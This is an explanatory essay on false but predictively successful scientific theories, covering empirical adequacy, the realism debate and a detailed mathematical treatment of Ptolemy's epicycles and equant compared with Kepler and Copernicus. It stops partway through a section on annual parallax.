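# Scientific theories that predicted well and were false, from Ptolemy to phlogiston

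## What it means for a false theory to predict well

Scientists have used some false theories successfully for decades or centuries. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with Ptolemy's system, which put a motionless Earth at or near the centre of the universe. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Physicists derived correct results about heat by assuming an invisible fluid, and about light by assuming a medium that filled all of space, but later physicists abandoned both assumptions. Philosophers of science study these cases mainly because they bear on how far we should believe what current theories imply about things nobody can see. To follow that debate, we need to distinguish several ways in which a theory can be "right", which we can do using the example of a clock.

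### Two clocks

René Descartes's *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) explains magnetism, fire and much else by the shapes and motions of particles too small to perceive. Near the end, Descartes concedes that a craftsman could make two equally reliable clocks that look alike from outside but have quite different mechanisms, and that God could likewise have produced the visible world in many different ways. He was content if his account agreed with all the phenomena, because medicine, mechanics and the other practical arts deal only with what the senses can detect.

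Suppose a coiled spring drives a clock whose works are sealed in a case and too small to see with the naked eye. One owner believes that a spring drives it, and another believes that a falling weight does. Both assume the same gearing, so both expect the minute hand to go round once an hour and the hour hand once every twelve hours. The owner who wrongly believes in the weight catches her trains as reliably as the other owner.

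An account is *coherent* if its parts do not contradict one another. A coherent account can still make false predictions about the dial. The weight account is coherent, but so is an account on which the gearing takes the hour hand round in ten hours. If the hands start together at noon, this second account implies that the hour hand will point to six at five o'clock.

*Fit with the available evidence* is agreement with the observations people have made so far. An account must be coherent to fit the evidence, because one that contradicts itself implies every reading and its denial, but it must also match the observations. Suppose someone believes that a clock is driven by a falling weight and will stop after eight days, when the weight has no room left to fall. The clock is actually driven by a spring that runs for a month. She watches for a week, and every reading agrees with her account.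 Her account fits all the evidence she has at that point, but it is already wrong about the ninth day, when the clock will still be running.

An account is *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things and events, past, present and future, is true. Suppose an account says that a falling weight drives a clock that actually runs on a spring. If the imaginary weight would take a month to fall, and the spring runs down in exactly that time, the account is correct about the position of the hands throughout the month. It is still not *true*, because truth requires it to be correct about the works as well, and the clock contains no weight.

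Newton held that bodies move through absolute space, although observers can only detect how bodies move relative to one another. If two bodies have absolute velocities *u*₁ and *u*₂, their relative velocity is *u*₁ − *u*₂. Adding the same constant velocity *v* to both doesn't change this, since (*u*₁ + *v*) − (*u*₂ + *v*) = *u*₁ − *u*₂. It doesn't change their accelerations either, and the forces in Newton's mechanics depend on accelerations. So we can add to Newton's theory the postulate that the solar system's centre of gravity is at rest, or that it moves at some particular constant velocity, and every version will predict the same observable motions, even though at most one can be true.

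### How much empirical adequacy demands

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used the Newtonian example in *The Scientific Image* (1980), which gave "empirical adequacy" its standard meaning. His short definition is roughly the one above. His exact definition, in the chapter "To Save the Phenomena", treats a theory as a family of models, each a way the world could be if the theory were true. Some parts of each model represent observable things. The theory is empirically adequate if, in at least one model, those parts match the structure of everything we could report from measuring the actual world. For the clock, the hands are the observable part, and the model with a month-long drop contains a match for every position they take.

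The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* uses "observable" in a narrow sense: something is observable if there are circumstances in which people would perceive it unaided if it were present. The moons of Jupiter qualify, because a traveller who went there would see them. Electrons do not, and neither do cells, since on this view a person at a microscope sees an image rather than the cell. The clock needed tiny works because a full-sized spring in a locked case is observable, so an account that put a weight there would be wrong about something observable. The philosopher Paul Churchland objected that the line reflects an accident of human biology, since people can change where they stand but not how large they are. Van Fraassen replied that his line separated things people have reason to believe in different ways, not two sorts of thing in nature.

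The definition of empirical adequacy is also wider than the phrase "past, present and future" suggests, because it covers events that nobody observes, such as the movement of a clock's hands at three in the morning in an empty room. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, discusses van Fraassen's extreme example of the number of bacteria in an Antarctic colony during twelve hours several million years before there were human beings. Nobody will ever count those bacteria, but an empirically adequate theory of bacterial growth has to fit their number.

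Empirical adequacy requires a theory to be right only about observable events that actually happen. If a clock runs on a spring, a theory that says it runs on a weight wrongly implies that it would stop if someone laid it on its back. The theory is still empirically adequate if nobody ever takes the clock off the wall. It lacks a stronger property that some philosophers have defined, modal empirical adequacy, which requires a theory to be right about possible observations as well as actual ones. The difference matters to anyone who wants to do something with the clock that nobody has done before.

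Hricko prefers a weaker standard, on which a theory need only fit what people actually observe at some time. He argues that scientists can work towards meeting this standard, whereas nothing they do brings them closer to fitting facts that will always be out of reach. The usual objection, due to Gideon Rosen, concerns an archaeologist whose theory of Etruscan urns fits every urn observed so far. One site remains unexcavated. If fitting the observed urns were the main aim of science, the archaeologist could guarantee success by destroying the site. Hricko answers that science has many aims and that this is only one of them. That seems a fair reply, though in making it he concedes that fitting the observations is not enough by itself.

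On either standard, we can check only whether a theory fits the available evidence. Rosen pointed out that the evidence available at a given time does not favour the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena over the hypothesis that it fits those observed so far. The owner of the clock was in this position at the end of her week.

### Where the historical theories stood

If an observation ever counted against a theory, the theory had always been wrong about something observable, even when it agreed with every known fact. Most of the famous false theories were wrong in this way, and so were not empirically adequate, although they fitted much of the evidence of their day and some predicted facts that nobody had known. No observation could expose a theory that was empirically adequate but false. The historical record therefore shows only the false theories that people detected,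 and does not directly indicate how many others there might be.

These theories also did not fit every known fact, even when they were most successful, and few theories do. The philosopher Richard Healey notes that scientists go on using theories they know cannot account for all the phenomena in their field. A usable notion of success has to allow for this. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, counts a theory as successful if it has broad scope, has explained things in a variety of settings, and has led to confirmed predictions. He warns against asking for much more, since on a strict enough test most of science would count as unsuccessful and there would be little success left to explain.

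Theories can also be false because they misdescribe something real or because they posit something that doesn't exist. Niels Bohr's early theory of the electron was wrong in important respects about how electrons behave, but electrons exist, so philosophers say that "electron" in his theory refers to something. "Phlogiston" and "ether" refer to nothing. Laudan gives examples of successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing, and of unsuccessful theories whose central terms do refer. By the 1830s physicists were explaining the attraction between oppositely charged bodies by an electrical fluid that they supposed gathered on the bodies' surfaces, though no such fluid exists. The atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemistry, whose atoms do exist, did so badly that most chemists dropped it. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents was also unsuccessful for some thirty years, until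 geologists revived it in a heavily modified form.

### Realism, instrumentalism and the no-miracles argument

*Scientific realism* is the view that successful, mature theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about unobservable things. In Alan Musgrave's phrase, from *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, science "seeks the truth and sometimes finds it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* breaks the position into three commitments:

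1. The world that scientists investigate exists independently of anyone's mind.
2. Claims about unobservable things mean what they appear to mean, and are true or false.
3. The best theories give knowledge of such things, and not only of what people can observe.

Realists usually reserve this trust for theories that belong to well-established fields and were not devised merely to fit known facts. They accept that even these theories are probably not true in every detail, which is why they call them "approximately" true and why there is a large literature on verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth.

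*Instrumentalism* is the view that theories are tools for predicting and organising observations. Traditional instrumentalists reject the second commitment. They hold that a statement about electrons, read literally, is neither true nor false, and that "electron" might just be shorthand for a white streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes particle tracks visible. An instrumentalist about the clock would treat talk of weights and springs as a convenient way to work out where the hands will be, and would see no further question about which of them the clock really contained.

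Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism resembles instrumentalism in what it asks people to believe, but differs over what theories mean. He reads theories as literally as realists do, so a theory's claims about unobservable things are either true or false. For him, accepting a theory involves believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work within it, while one may remain agnostic about the rest. He claims that science can do its work without belief in electrons, though he does not call that belief irrational.

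The *no-miracles argument* is the best-known argument for realism. Its name comes from Hilary Putnam, who wrote in 1975 that on every philosophy except realism, science's success would be a miracle. The argument holds that the best theories predict and explain so accurately that their accuracy would be an astonishing coincidence if they were far from the truth. As *Scientific Realism* (Lyons 2015) presents the reasoning, approximate truth explains this accuracy without coincidence and is the only explanation available, so it is the best one.

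Descartes argued from a theory's success to its truth long before Putnam did. He imagined a message in cipher that turns into good Latin when someone guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet. The guess could still be wrong, but that is hard to believe if the message is long. Descartes thought his physics was in the same position, since a few principles had accounted for so many properties of magnets, fire and the heavens that they could hardly be false. Physicists later abandoned most of that physics, including its denial that empty space is possible.

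Van Fraassen answers the argument with an analogy to Darwinian selection. Theories compete and scientists discard those that predict badly, so it is no surprise that the survivors predict well, whether or not they are true about unobservable things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on realism records a doubt about this reply, which is that selection may explain why the theories now in use are successful but leaves open what makes a particular theory succeed. The encyclopedia's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the main historical argument against realism, the pessimistic induction, as an inference from the fate of successful past theories to the same fate for present ones.

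### The cases

The dates below are approximate and run from the first influential version of an idea to the time when most specialists had given it up. Vulcan is an exception because it was a single supposed planet within Newton's theory, so astronomers could settle whether it existed by looking for it.

| Case | Dates | What its supporters posited | Best success | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
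| Epicycles | 2nd century to 17th century, in Ptolemy's version | Planets ride on small circles whose centres travel round larger ones, with the Earth at rest | Usable predictions of planetary positions, including the periods when planets appear to move backwards | Kepler's elliptical orbits round the Sun, which Newton then derived from gravity |
| Phlogiston | About 1700 to the 1790s | A substance that escapes from things when they burn and from metals when they rust | One explanation for burning, rusting and breathing | Lavoisier's chemistry of oxygen |
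| Caloric | 1780s to about 1850 | A weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones | Laplace's correction to Newton's value for the speed of sound | Thermodynamics, and heat as the motion of particles |
| Ether | 1810s to the early 20th century, in its wave-theory form | A medium that fills space and carries light as waves | Fresnel's laws for the reflection of light, and the bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow | The electromagnetic field, which needs no medium |
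| Miasma and humours | Antiquity to the late 19th century | Foul air from rotting matter, or an imbalance among four bodily fluids, causes disease | Sewers and street cleaning, which reduced disease | The germ theory of disease |
| Vulcan | 1859 to 1915 | A planet closer to the Sun than Mercury | An explanation, within Newton's theory, for a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit | Einstein's general relativity |

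## How Ptolemy's epicycles fitted the planets

Planets drift eastwards against the stars, but from time to time each one slows, stops, moves backwards for weeks or months and then goes forwards again. Mars does this about every 780 days. These backward, or *retrograde*, loops are unevenly spaced round the sky and vary in width. Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, reproduced all of this fairly well with the geometrical models in his *Almagest*. Moore, Smith and Mertens (2026), in *Astronomia Ova*, note that where orbits are nearly circular his theory predicts almost the same motions as Kepler's.

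### Deferent, epicycle, eccentric and equant

From about the third century BC, Greek astronomers put each planet on a small circle, the *epicycle*, whose centre travelled round a larger circle, the *deferent*, with the Earth in the middle. We can write this compactly with complex numbers, where exp(*iθ*) stands for the point at angle *θ* on a circle of radius 1. The planet's position at time *t*, seen from the Earth, is

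*z*(*t*) = *R* exp(*iωt*) + *r* exp(*iΩt*)

Here *R* is the radius of the deferent, *ω* is the rate at which the epicycle's centre goes round the deferent, *r* is the radius of the epicycle, and *Ω* is the rate at which the planet goes round the epicycle.

The planet comes closest to the Earth when it is on the inner side of its epicycle. The deferent then carries it forwards at speed *Rω* and the epicycle carries it backwards at speed *rΩ*, so it appears to go backwards if *rΩ* is greater than *Rω*. For Mars we can set *r* = 1 and *R* = 1.52, with the planet going round the epicycle once a year and the epicycle's centre going round the deferent once in 1.88 years. If the backward speed is 1, the forward speed is 1.52/1.88, or 0.81, so Mars appears to go backwards. This happens again when Mars has made one more turn round the epicycle than the epicycle's centre has made round the deferent,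 which takes 2.14 years, or about 780 days.

The figures 1.52 and 1.88 are Mars's average distance from the Sun and the length of its year, as multiples of the Earth's. Mars's position as seen from the Earth is its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's position relative to the Sun. Both planets follow nearly circular orbits, so the two terms of the formula correspond to two real motions. As Fitzpatrick (2010) explains in *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System*, the deferents of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn represent the planets' own orbits and their epicycles represent the Earth's, while for Mercury and Venus it is the other way round.

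With only these two circles, every retrograde loop would be the same size and the loops would be evenly spaced. Astronomers before Ptolemy therefore moved the centre of the deferent away from the Earth, which makes the deferent an *eccentric* circle and adds a constant to the formula. Loops on the nearer side then look wider and further apart. According to Díez, Recio and Carman (2022, *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*), the eccentric deferent gave the right times and places for the loops but the wrong widths, and for Mars it left errors of several degrees.

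Ptolemy himself added the *equant*, a point as far from the centre of the deferent as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. He made the epicycle's centre vary in speed so that, seen from the equant, it covered equal angles in equal times. It therefore moved faster when it was nearer the Earth. This removed most of the remaining error for Mars.

### What more circles could do

We could add a third circle to the second, a fourth to the third, and so on. If the whole path repeats after a time *T*, the position becomes

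*z*(*t*) = Σ *c*ₙ exp(2π*int*/*T*)

where *n* runs over the whole numbers, positive and negative. Each term is a circle. The size of *c*ₙ is its radius, the angle of *c*ₙ is its starting position, and terms with negative *n* turn the other way. The term with *n* = 0 doesn't turn at all, so it does the job of the eccentric. Mathematicians call such a sum a Fourier series, and *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) includes epicycles among its applications.

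Nineteenth-century mathematicians proved that these sums can come as close as we like to any continuous path that repeats. Two circles are enough for an ellipse with half-axes *a* and *b*, since

*a* cos *t* + *ib* sin *t* = ½(*a* + *b*) exp(*it*) + ½(*a* − *b*) exp(−*it*)

With enough circles, a planet could trace the outline of a cartoon face.

The general idea that planets move on combinations of circles is compatible with almost any observed motion. A particular model is much more restrictive. Ptolemy's model for the longitude of an outer planet (its position along the zodiac) has seven adjustable numbers: the ratio of the two circles' radii, the two rates of turning, the two starting positions, and the distance and direction of the larger circle's centre from the Earth. Once an astronomer has set these numbers, the model gives the planet's longitude on every later date, and one night's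 observation can show that it is wrong.

Carman, in *La refutabilidad del sistema de epiciclos y deferentes de Ptolomeo*, calls it something of a cliché that nobody could have refuted Ptolemy's theory before the telescope. He argues that the theory was irrefutable in one sense but not in another, using the idea of a *guiding principle*, a law so general that it has testable consequences only when combined with more specific laws. For example, Newton's second law of motion, "force equals mass times acceleration", has no consequences for a planet's path until we specify what forces act on the planet.

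By Fitzpatrick's count, Ptolemy's model of the Sun and planets has 12 circles: one for the Sun, two for each of the five planets and an extra one for Mercury. Fitzpatrick calls it a myth that astronomers spent centuries adding circles to fix discrepancies, until the system became absurdly complicated. An astronomer who did that would soon be fitting the errors in the observations, which statisticians call overfitting. Mercury's extra circle does fit this description, since Ptolemy added it to match poor observations of a planet that never appears far from the Sun, and it corresponds to nothing real.

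Van Brummelen (2006), in *Taking Latitude with Ptolemy*, writes that a number of later Muslim astronomers revised or replaced Ptolemy's model, but not to improve its predictions. Many of them disliked the equant because it gave up uniform rotation about a circle's own centre. The equant was a compact device, though. *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* points out, in terms of Fourier series, that reproducing it exactly with uniformly turning circles would take infinitely many of them.

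### Why the equant worked

Johannes Kepler concluded in the early seventeenth century that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The *eccentricity* *e* of the ellipse is the distance from its centre to a focus, divided by half its longest diameter. It is zero for a circle and small for most planets.

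To compare Ptolemy's device with Kepler's laws, we can apply it to a planet going round the Sun, as Fitzpatrick does in *Model of Ptolemy*. Take a circle of radius 1, with the Sun at distance *e* on one side of the centre and the equant at distance *e* on the other. Let *M* be the planet's angle as seen from the equant, measured from the direction of its closest approach to the Sun, so that *M* grows steadily with time. Let *T* be its angle as seen from the Sun. The Sun and the equant are 2*e* apart, so the Sun lies 2*e* sin *M* to one side of the line from the equant to the planet. If *q* is the small angle by which *T* exceeds *M*, and *r* is now the planet's distance from the Sun, then

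sin *q* = 2*e* sin *M* / *r*

The distance *r* is roughly 1 − *e* cos *M*, and dividing by that is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 + *e* cos *M*. Since 2 sin *M* cos *M* = sin 2*M*, and a small angle nearly equals its sine, the equant gives

*T* = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*

Fitzpatrick (2010) expands Kepler's laws to the same order and gets

*T* = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + (5/4)*e*² sin 2*M*

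The formulas differ by ¼*e*² sin 2*M*, which is largest when the planet is 45 degrees from either end of the long axis of its orbit. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across.

| Planet | Eccentricity | Largest gap between equant and Kepler, seen from the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Venus | 0.0068 | under 0.1 arcminutes |
| Earth | 0.0167 | 0.2 arcminutes |
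| Jupiter | 0.0484 | 2.0 arcminutes |
| Saturn | 0.0541 | 2.5 arcminutes |
| Mars | 0.0934 | 7.5 arcminutes |
| Mercury | 0.2056 | about 36 arcminutes |

Moore and colleagues explain why a planet's true motion nearly has an equant. Under Kepler's laws, the planet's angular speed about the empty focus, the one without the Sun, is inversely proportional to the product of its distances from the two foci. The sum of those distances is constant on an ellipse, so their product is nearly constant when the distances are nearly equal. For Mars, the angular speed about the empty focus varies by less than one percent. Ptolemy's equant is almost exactly where the empty focus should be.

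The formulas also show why an eccentric circle alone could not fit both a planet's angle and its distance. If the planet moves uniformly about the circle's centre, the term 2*e* sin *M* is right only if the centre is 2*e* from the Sun. The distance then varies twice as much as it should. Mars at its closest would be about 0.24 Earth–Sun distances from the Earth instead of about 0.38, and its loops there would look much too wide. If the centre is only *e* from the Sun, the distances are right but the angle is wrong by up to 5 degrees. Ptolemy could get both nearly right by separating the centre of the circle from the centre of uniform motion.

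### Kepler's eight arcminutes

Kepler inherited the observations of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which were accurate to one or two arcminutes. Working with the Sun at the centre, he improved Ptolemy's scheme, in particular by giving the Earth's orbit an equant too, but it still missed Mars by up to about 8 arcminutes. The approximate calculation above gives 7.5 arcminutes.

Kepler first tried to keep the circle and move the equant. By the same algebra, if the circle's centre is 1.25*e* from the Sun and the equant is a further 0.75*e* beyond it, the angle agrees with his later laws to second order. But the distance then varies by 1.25*e* either way, which is too much. Moore and colleagues report that when Kepler adjusted the equant to fit the angles, he got the distances wrong, and vice versa. After five years of testing models, he gave up both circles and equants.

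Replacing the circle with an ellipse would not have closed the gap either, because at this order the gap comes from the equant. An ellipse with uniform motion about its empty focus gives the same *e*² sin 2*M* term as Ptolemy's circle. Several astronomers of the mid-1600s, including Seth Ward and Ismaël Boulliau, used such a theory after Kepler had published, partly because it made positions much easier to calculate.

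Eight arcminutes is the error as seen from the Sun. When the Earth passes between the Sun and Mars, Mars is much closer to us than to the Sun, so the same displacement looks about three times as large. That may be why *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) gives the equant's error for Mars as 30 arcminutes.

Fitzpatrick, in *Kepler's Model of the Solar System*, suggests that if Tycho's observations had been slightly worse, or Mars's orbit slightly rounder, Kepler might have settled for a perfected version of Ptolemy's model. The table supports him. The model's errors for Jupiter and Saturn are little more than Tycho's margin of error, and Mercury is hard to observe, so the case against the equant depended heavily on Mars. The difference was too small for Ptolemy to detect.

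### Errors in the tables, and the Moon

Ptolemy's own tables were less accurate than Kepler's figure, which is for a corrected model with carefully fitted numbers. Van Brummelen says that the *Almagest* models could predict the positions of some planets centuries ahead "to within a couple of degrees". That is 120 arcminutes, far more than the error the equant causes for any planet except Mercury, so most of the error must have come from elsewhere. Small mistakes in the rates of turning build up over centuries. Ptolemy also had Mars go round its epicycle at a uniform rate, which in effect ignored the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit.

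Ptolemy's model of the Moon failed more seriously. Hipparchus, the leading Greek astronomer of the second century BC, had a lunar model that worked well at new and full moon, so it was good for predicting lunar eclipses. Ptolemy found a further irregularity that depends on the Moon's phase. To account for it, he brought the Moon's epicycle closer to the Earth at half moon, which increased the epicycle's effect on the Moon's direction. The model gave reasonably accurate longitudes, but Fitzpatrick notes that it makes the Moon's distance vary by a factor of about two every month. Carman gives Ptolemy's greatest distance as 64⅙ Earth radii, so the least would be little more than 30. The Moon should therefore sometimes look almost twice as wide as at other times, but its apparent width actually varies by about 14 percent.

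Díez and colleagues point out that Ptolemy took the changes in the Moon's distance literally and tried to reconcile them with its parallax, the shift in its apparent position when people view it from different places. So we can't excuse the theory's failure by supposing that he meant his circles only as calculating devices. His theory was therefore not empirically adequate, and anyone could have seen that by comparing the apparent sizes of a half moon and a full moon.

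### Did Ptolemy predict anything new?

The successes described so far are fits to known motions, which realists do not usually take as a sign of truth. The no-miracles argument usually relies on *novel* predictions, which are correct predictions of facts that nobody knew or that the theorist didn't use in building the theory. Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that Ptolemy made several, from hypotheses that later theories do not seem to have kept even approximately.

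Carman and Díez's best-developed example of a successful prediction is the brightness of Mars. A planet could trace a retrograde loop against the stars by going round its epicycle in either direction. Ptolemy chose the direction that gave the right changes in speed. That choice also puts Mars closest to the Earth in the middle of its loop, so Mars should be brightest then, and it is. Carman and Díez argue from the historical record that Ptolemy did not use the change in brightness to build the model.

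In the 2022 paper, Díez and colleagues add that Mars should be brighter in some loops than in others, because the off-centre deferent brings it closer in those loops. They regard this prediction as certainly novel because, they say, the difference can be seen only with a modern telescope. That is true of Mars's apparent size, but the difference in brightness is visible to the naked eye, since Mars is several times brighter at its closest approaches than at its most distant ones. Ptolemy may still not have used this fact, but establishing that requires historical evidence, as it does for the first prediction.

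Some critics doubt that the case bears on realism at all, partly because planetary orbits are observable and the realism debate is about unobservable things. Díez and colleagues reply that we see planets moving but do not see *that* they move on epicycles, just as we see the pans of a balance go up and down without seeing that one object is heavier. By van Fraassen's standard, though, the orbits are as observable as Jupiter's moons, since a traveller far above the solar system could watch Mars go round the Sun. Ptolemy was wrong about something that people could not observe in his day but could in principle, so his mistake is a less direct precedent for being wrong about electrons.

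Another objection is that ancient astronomers did not believe in the epicycles. In reply, Díez and colleagues cite the evidence from the Moon and Ptolemy's *Planetary Hypotheses*, where he fits the planets' circles together with no empty space between them. They also argue that his attitude is irrelevant, because if successful novel predictions are evidence that a theory is true, they should be evidence whatever its inventor thought.

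The more promising reply comes from *selective realism*, the view that success supports only the parts of a theory that did the work. To test it, Díez and colleagues turn Kepler's model into Ptolemy's step by step:

1. Replace the equal-area law for Mars with an equant.
2. Replace Mars's ellipse with a circle.
3. Make the same two changes to the Earth's orbit.
4. Treat the Earth as fixed and let the Sun move.
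5. Redraw the combined motion as a deferent and an epicycle.
6. Merge the epicycle's centre with its centre of uniform motion, as Ptolemy did.

Steps 4 and 5 leave Mars's predicted direction unchanged, and the others change it only slightly. This explains in detail why Ptolemy's theory predicted well. But Díez and colleagues deny that enough of his theory survives in Kepler's to satisfy a selective realist. For instance, Kepler's theory keeps the values of the epicycle's radius and speed, but they describe the Earth's orbit rather than any motion of Mars.

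A realist might answer that the surviving part of Ptolemy's theory is its account of the relative positions of the Earth, the Sun and Mars. Díez and colleagues dismiss this as trivial because they think the observations imply those positions, so any theory that fits the observations must keep them. That seems too quick, because astronomers observed directions, which do not determine distances, as Ptolemy's model of the Moon shows. The claim that Mars is closest to the Earth in the middle of its loop went beyond the observed directions. It was also true, Kepler kept it, and the prediction about brightness follows from it.

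The selective realist must still be able to pick out the trustworthy parts of a theory without knowing what replaced it, a condition that Díez and colleagues, and many realists, insist on. A second-century astronomer would have had to trust the distances that Ptolemy's models implied for Mars while rejecting those they implied for the Moon. He could have rejected the lunar distances by looking at the Moon, but that failure would have given him a reason to doubt the distances for Mars as well.

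## Choosing between Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho without better predictions

Kepler gave up Ptolemy's equant because Tycho's observations were accurate enough to expose an error of 8 arcminutes. Before that, astronomers chose between rival arrangements of the planets with much less evidence. Nicolaus Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* (1543) described a system in which the Sun is at rest and the Earth turns on its axis once a day and goes round the Sun with the other planets. In the 1580s Tycho proposed a compromise, in which the Sun goes round a motionless Earth once a year while the other planets go round the Sun.

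### Three systems with the same directions

Let **p** be the arrow from the Sun to a planet, and **e** the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. In Copernicus's system, the arrow from the Earth to the planet is **p** − **e**. In Tycho's system, the Sun circles a still Earth, and the arrow from the Earth to the Sun is −**e**. The planet circles the Sun as before, so the arrow from the Earth to the planet is −**e** + **p**, the same as in Copernicus's system.

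For example, suppose the Earth is at (1, 0) and Mars is at (0, 1.52), measured from the Sun in units of the Earth–Sun distance. In Copernicus's system, Mars is then at (−1, 1.52) from the Earth. In Tycho's, the Sun is at (−1, 0) from the Earth and Mars is at (0, 1.52) from the Sun, so Mars is again at (−1, 1.52) from the Earth. The two systems give the same direction and distance for every planet on every date.

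Ptolemy's system can match the directions too, because multiplying an arrow by a positive number *λ* changes its length but not its direction. *From heliocentrism to epicycles* (2022) uses this to build a Ptolemaic model from a Sun-centred one. The deferent and epicycle are *λ***p** and −*λ***e** for the outer planets, and the two are swapped for Mercury and Venus. Each planet can have its own *λ*, because the directions do not determine it. Setting every *λ* to 1 gives Tycho's system, although Timberlake (2013), in *Modeling the History of Astronomy*, notes that Ptolemy would never have used that scale.

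The models astronomers used did not agree exactly, because their numerical values and small corrections differed. But those differences had nothing to do with which body was at rest.

### Accuracy and the number of circles

Astronomers looked up planetary positions in tables. The Alfonsine Tables, from the thirteenth century, used Ptolemy's theory, and the Prutenic Tables of 1551 used Copernicus's. Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, compared predictions based on each theory with modern calculations of where the planets had been. The errors for Mars reached about 5 degrees with either theory.

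Tycho's notebooks record many comparisons of his own, which Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* has collected. These are the results for longitude:

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemaic prediction closer | Copernican prediction closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 |
| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 |
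| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 |
| All | 301 | 122 | 172 |

The Ptolemaic predictions of latitude, the distance north or south of the Sun's yearly path, were closer in 118 of 198 comparisons. Inference concludes from the longitudes that astronomers had "a good and purely observational reason" to adopt Copernicus's theory. This conclusion is too strong. More than half of the comparisons for Mars come from just two years, 1591 and 1593, often from neighbouring nights, so they count the same errors repeatedly. The Alfonsine Tables were also three centuries old, and updating their numbers would probably have improved the Ptolemaic predictions too. Above all, anyone who preferred the Copernican longitudes could use them and still believe that the Earth was stationary, as Tycho did.

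The Alfonsine and Copernican tables could both be badly wrong at the same time. On 10 August 1593, the Alfonsine tables put Mars more than 5 degrees too far forward, and the Copernican tables put it more than 4 degrees too far back.

Copernicus's system was not simpler in its details either. Gingerich counts 18 circles in it for the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, against 15 in Ptolemy's. Copernicus rejected the equant and needed small epicycles to reproduce its effect. In the popular story, he replaced 80 circles with 34. The 34 comes from an early sketch of his theory, and the 80 depends on the myth that later astronomers added epicycles to Ptolemy's system. When Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, he found only Ptolemy's original scheme.

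### What Copernicus gained

Copernicus complained that earlier astronomers had described each part of the heavens well but had not fitted the parts into one body, so that "the result would be monster rather than man". His own system linked several facts that Ptolemy had to build in separately.

Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go backwards only around *opposition*, when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. To get this result, Ptolemy had to keep the line from the epicycle's centre to the planet parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. For Mercury and Venus, which never appear far from the Sun, he had to keep the epicycle's centre on the Earth–Sun line. Nothing in his theory explained these rules. In Copernicus's system, Mars is at opposition when the Earth passes between it and the Sun. The Earth is then overtaking Mars, so Mars seems to move backwards, as a slower car does when we pass it.

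The planets' periods also increase with their distance from the Sun. Let *S* be the number of years between one retrograde loop and the next, and *T* the number of years the planet takes to go round the Sun. The Earth gains one lap on an outer planet in time *S*, so 1/*T* = 1 − 1/*S*. An inner planet gains one lap on the Earth in that time, so 1/*T* = 1 + 1/*S*. Venus has a loop every 1.60 years, which gives a period of 0.615 years, or 225 days. Mars has one every 2.14 years, which gives 1.88 years. The periods range from 88 days for Mercury to 29 years for Saturn. In Ptolemy's system, the Sun, Mercury and Venus all take a year on average to go round the zodiac, so their periods do not show which is nearest the Earth.

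Copernicus could also work out relative distances from observation. Venus never appears more than about 46 degrees from the Sun. At that limit, our line of sight just touches its orbit, so the lines from Venus to the Earth and to the Sun meet at a right angle. Venus's distance from the Sun is therefore sin 46°, or 0.72, times the Earth's.

Astronomers can observe that Mars takes about 106 days to go from opposition to a position 90 degrees from the Sun in the sky. The Earth laps Mars every 780 days, so in that time it gains 106/780 of a lap, or 49 degrees. The Sun, Earth and Mars then form a right triangle, which gives Mars a distance from the Sun of 1/cos 49°, or 1.52, times the Earth's.

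Ptolemy could make the same measurement of Venus, but for him 0.72 was only the ratio of the radius of Venus's epicycle to that of its deferent. This ratio did not fix *λ*, so it did not relate the distance of Venus to that of any other planet. He related the planets' distances by assuming that there was no empty space between their circles.

Tycho's system has all these advantages too, because it has the same distances and relative motions. Tycho admired Copernicus's astronomy, and according to *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus* he found even the moving Earth less objectionable than the equant. In his own system he could avoid both the moving Earth and the equant.

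### Osiander's preface

*De revolutionibus* opened with an unsigned preface by Andreas Osiander, a theologian who had supervised the book's printing. He wrote that astronomers cannot discover the true causes of the heavenly motions. In his view, their task was to invent hypotheses that let them calculate those motions correctly, and the hypotheses need not be true or even probable. On this reading, astronomers could use Copernicus's system to calculate without believing that the Earth moved, though Copernicus himself believed it did.

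Osiander's example was Venus, whose epicycle would bring it so close to the Earth that it should sometimes look more than four times as wide as at other times. He thought that all experience refuted this, but it was true. The planet's apparent width varies by a factor of about six, since its distance from the Earth ranges from 0.28 to 1.72 astronomical units. Observers could not see the change because the naked eye cannot make out the disc of Venus.

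The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem argued in 1908 that logic had been on Osiander's side, since the observations of the time did not favour either system. He was right about the planets' directions, but people also had evidence about the stars and falling bodies, and much of it counted against Copernicus.

### The case against a moving Earth

If the Earth goes round the Sun, we see the stars from different places during the year, so their directions should change slightly. Nobody at the time could detect this shift, called *annual parallax*. Copernicus argued that the stars were too far away for it to be noticeable.

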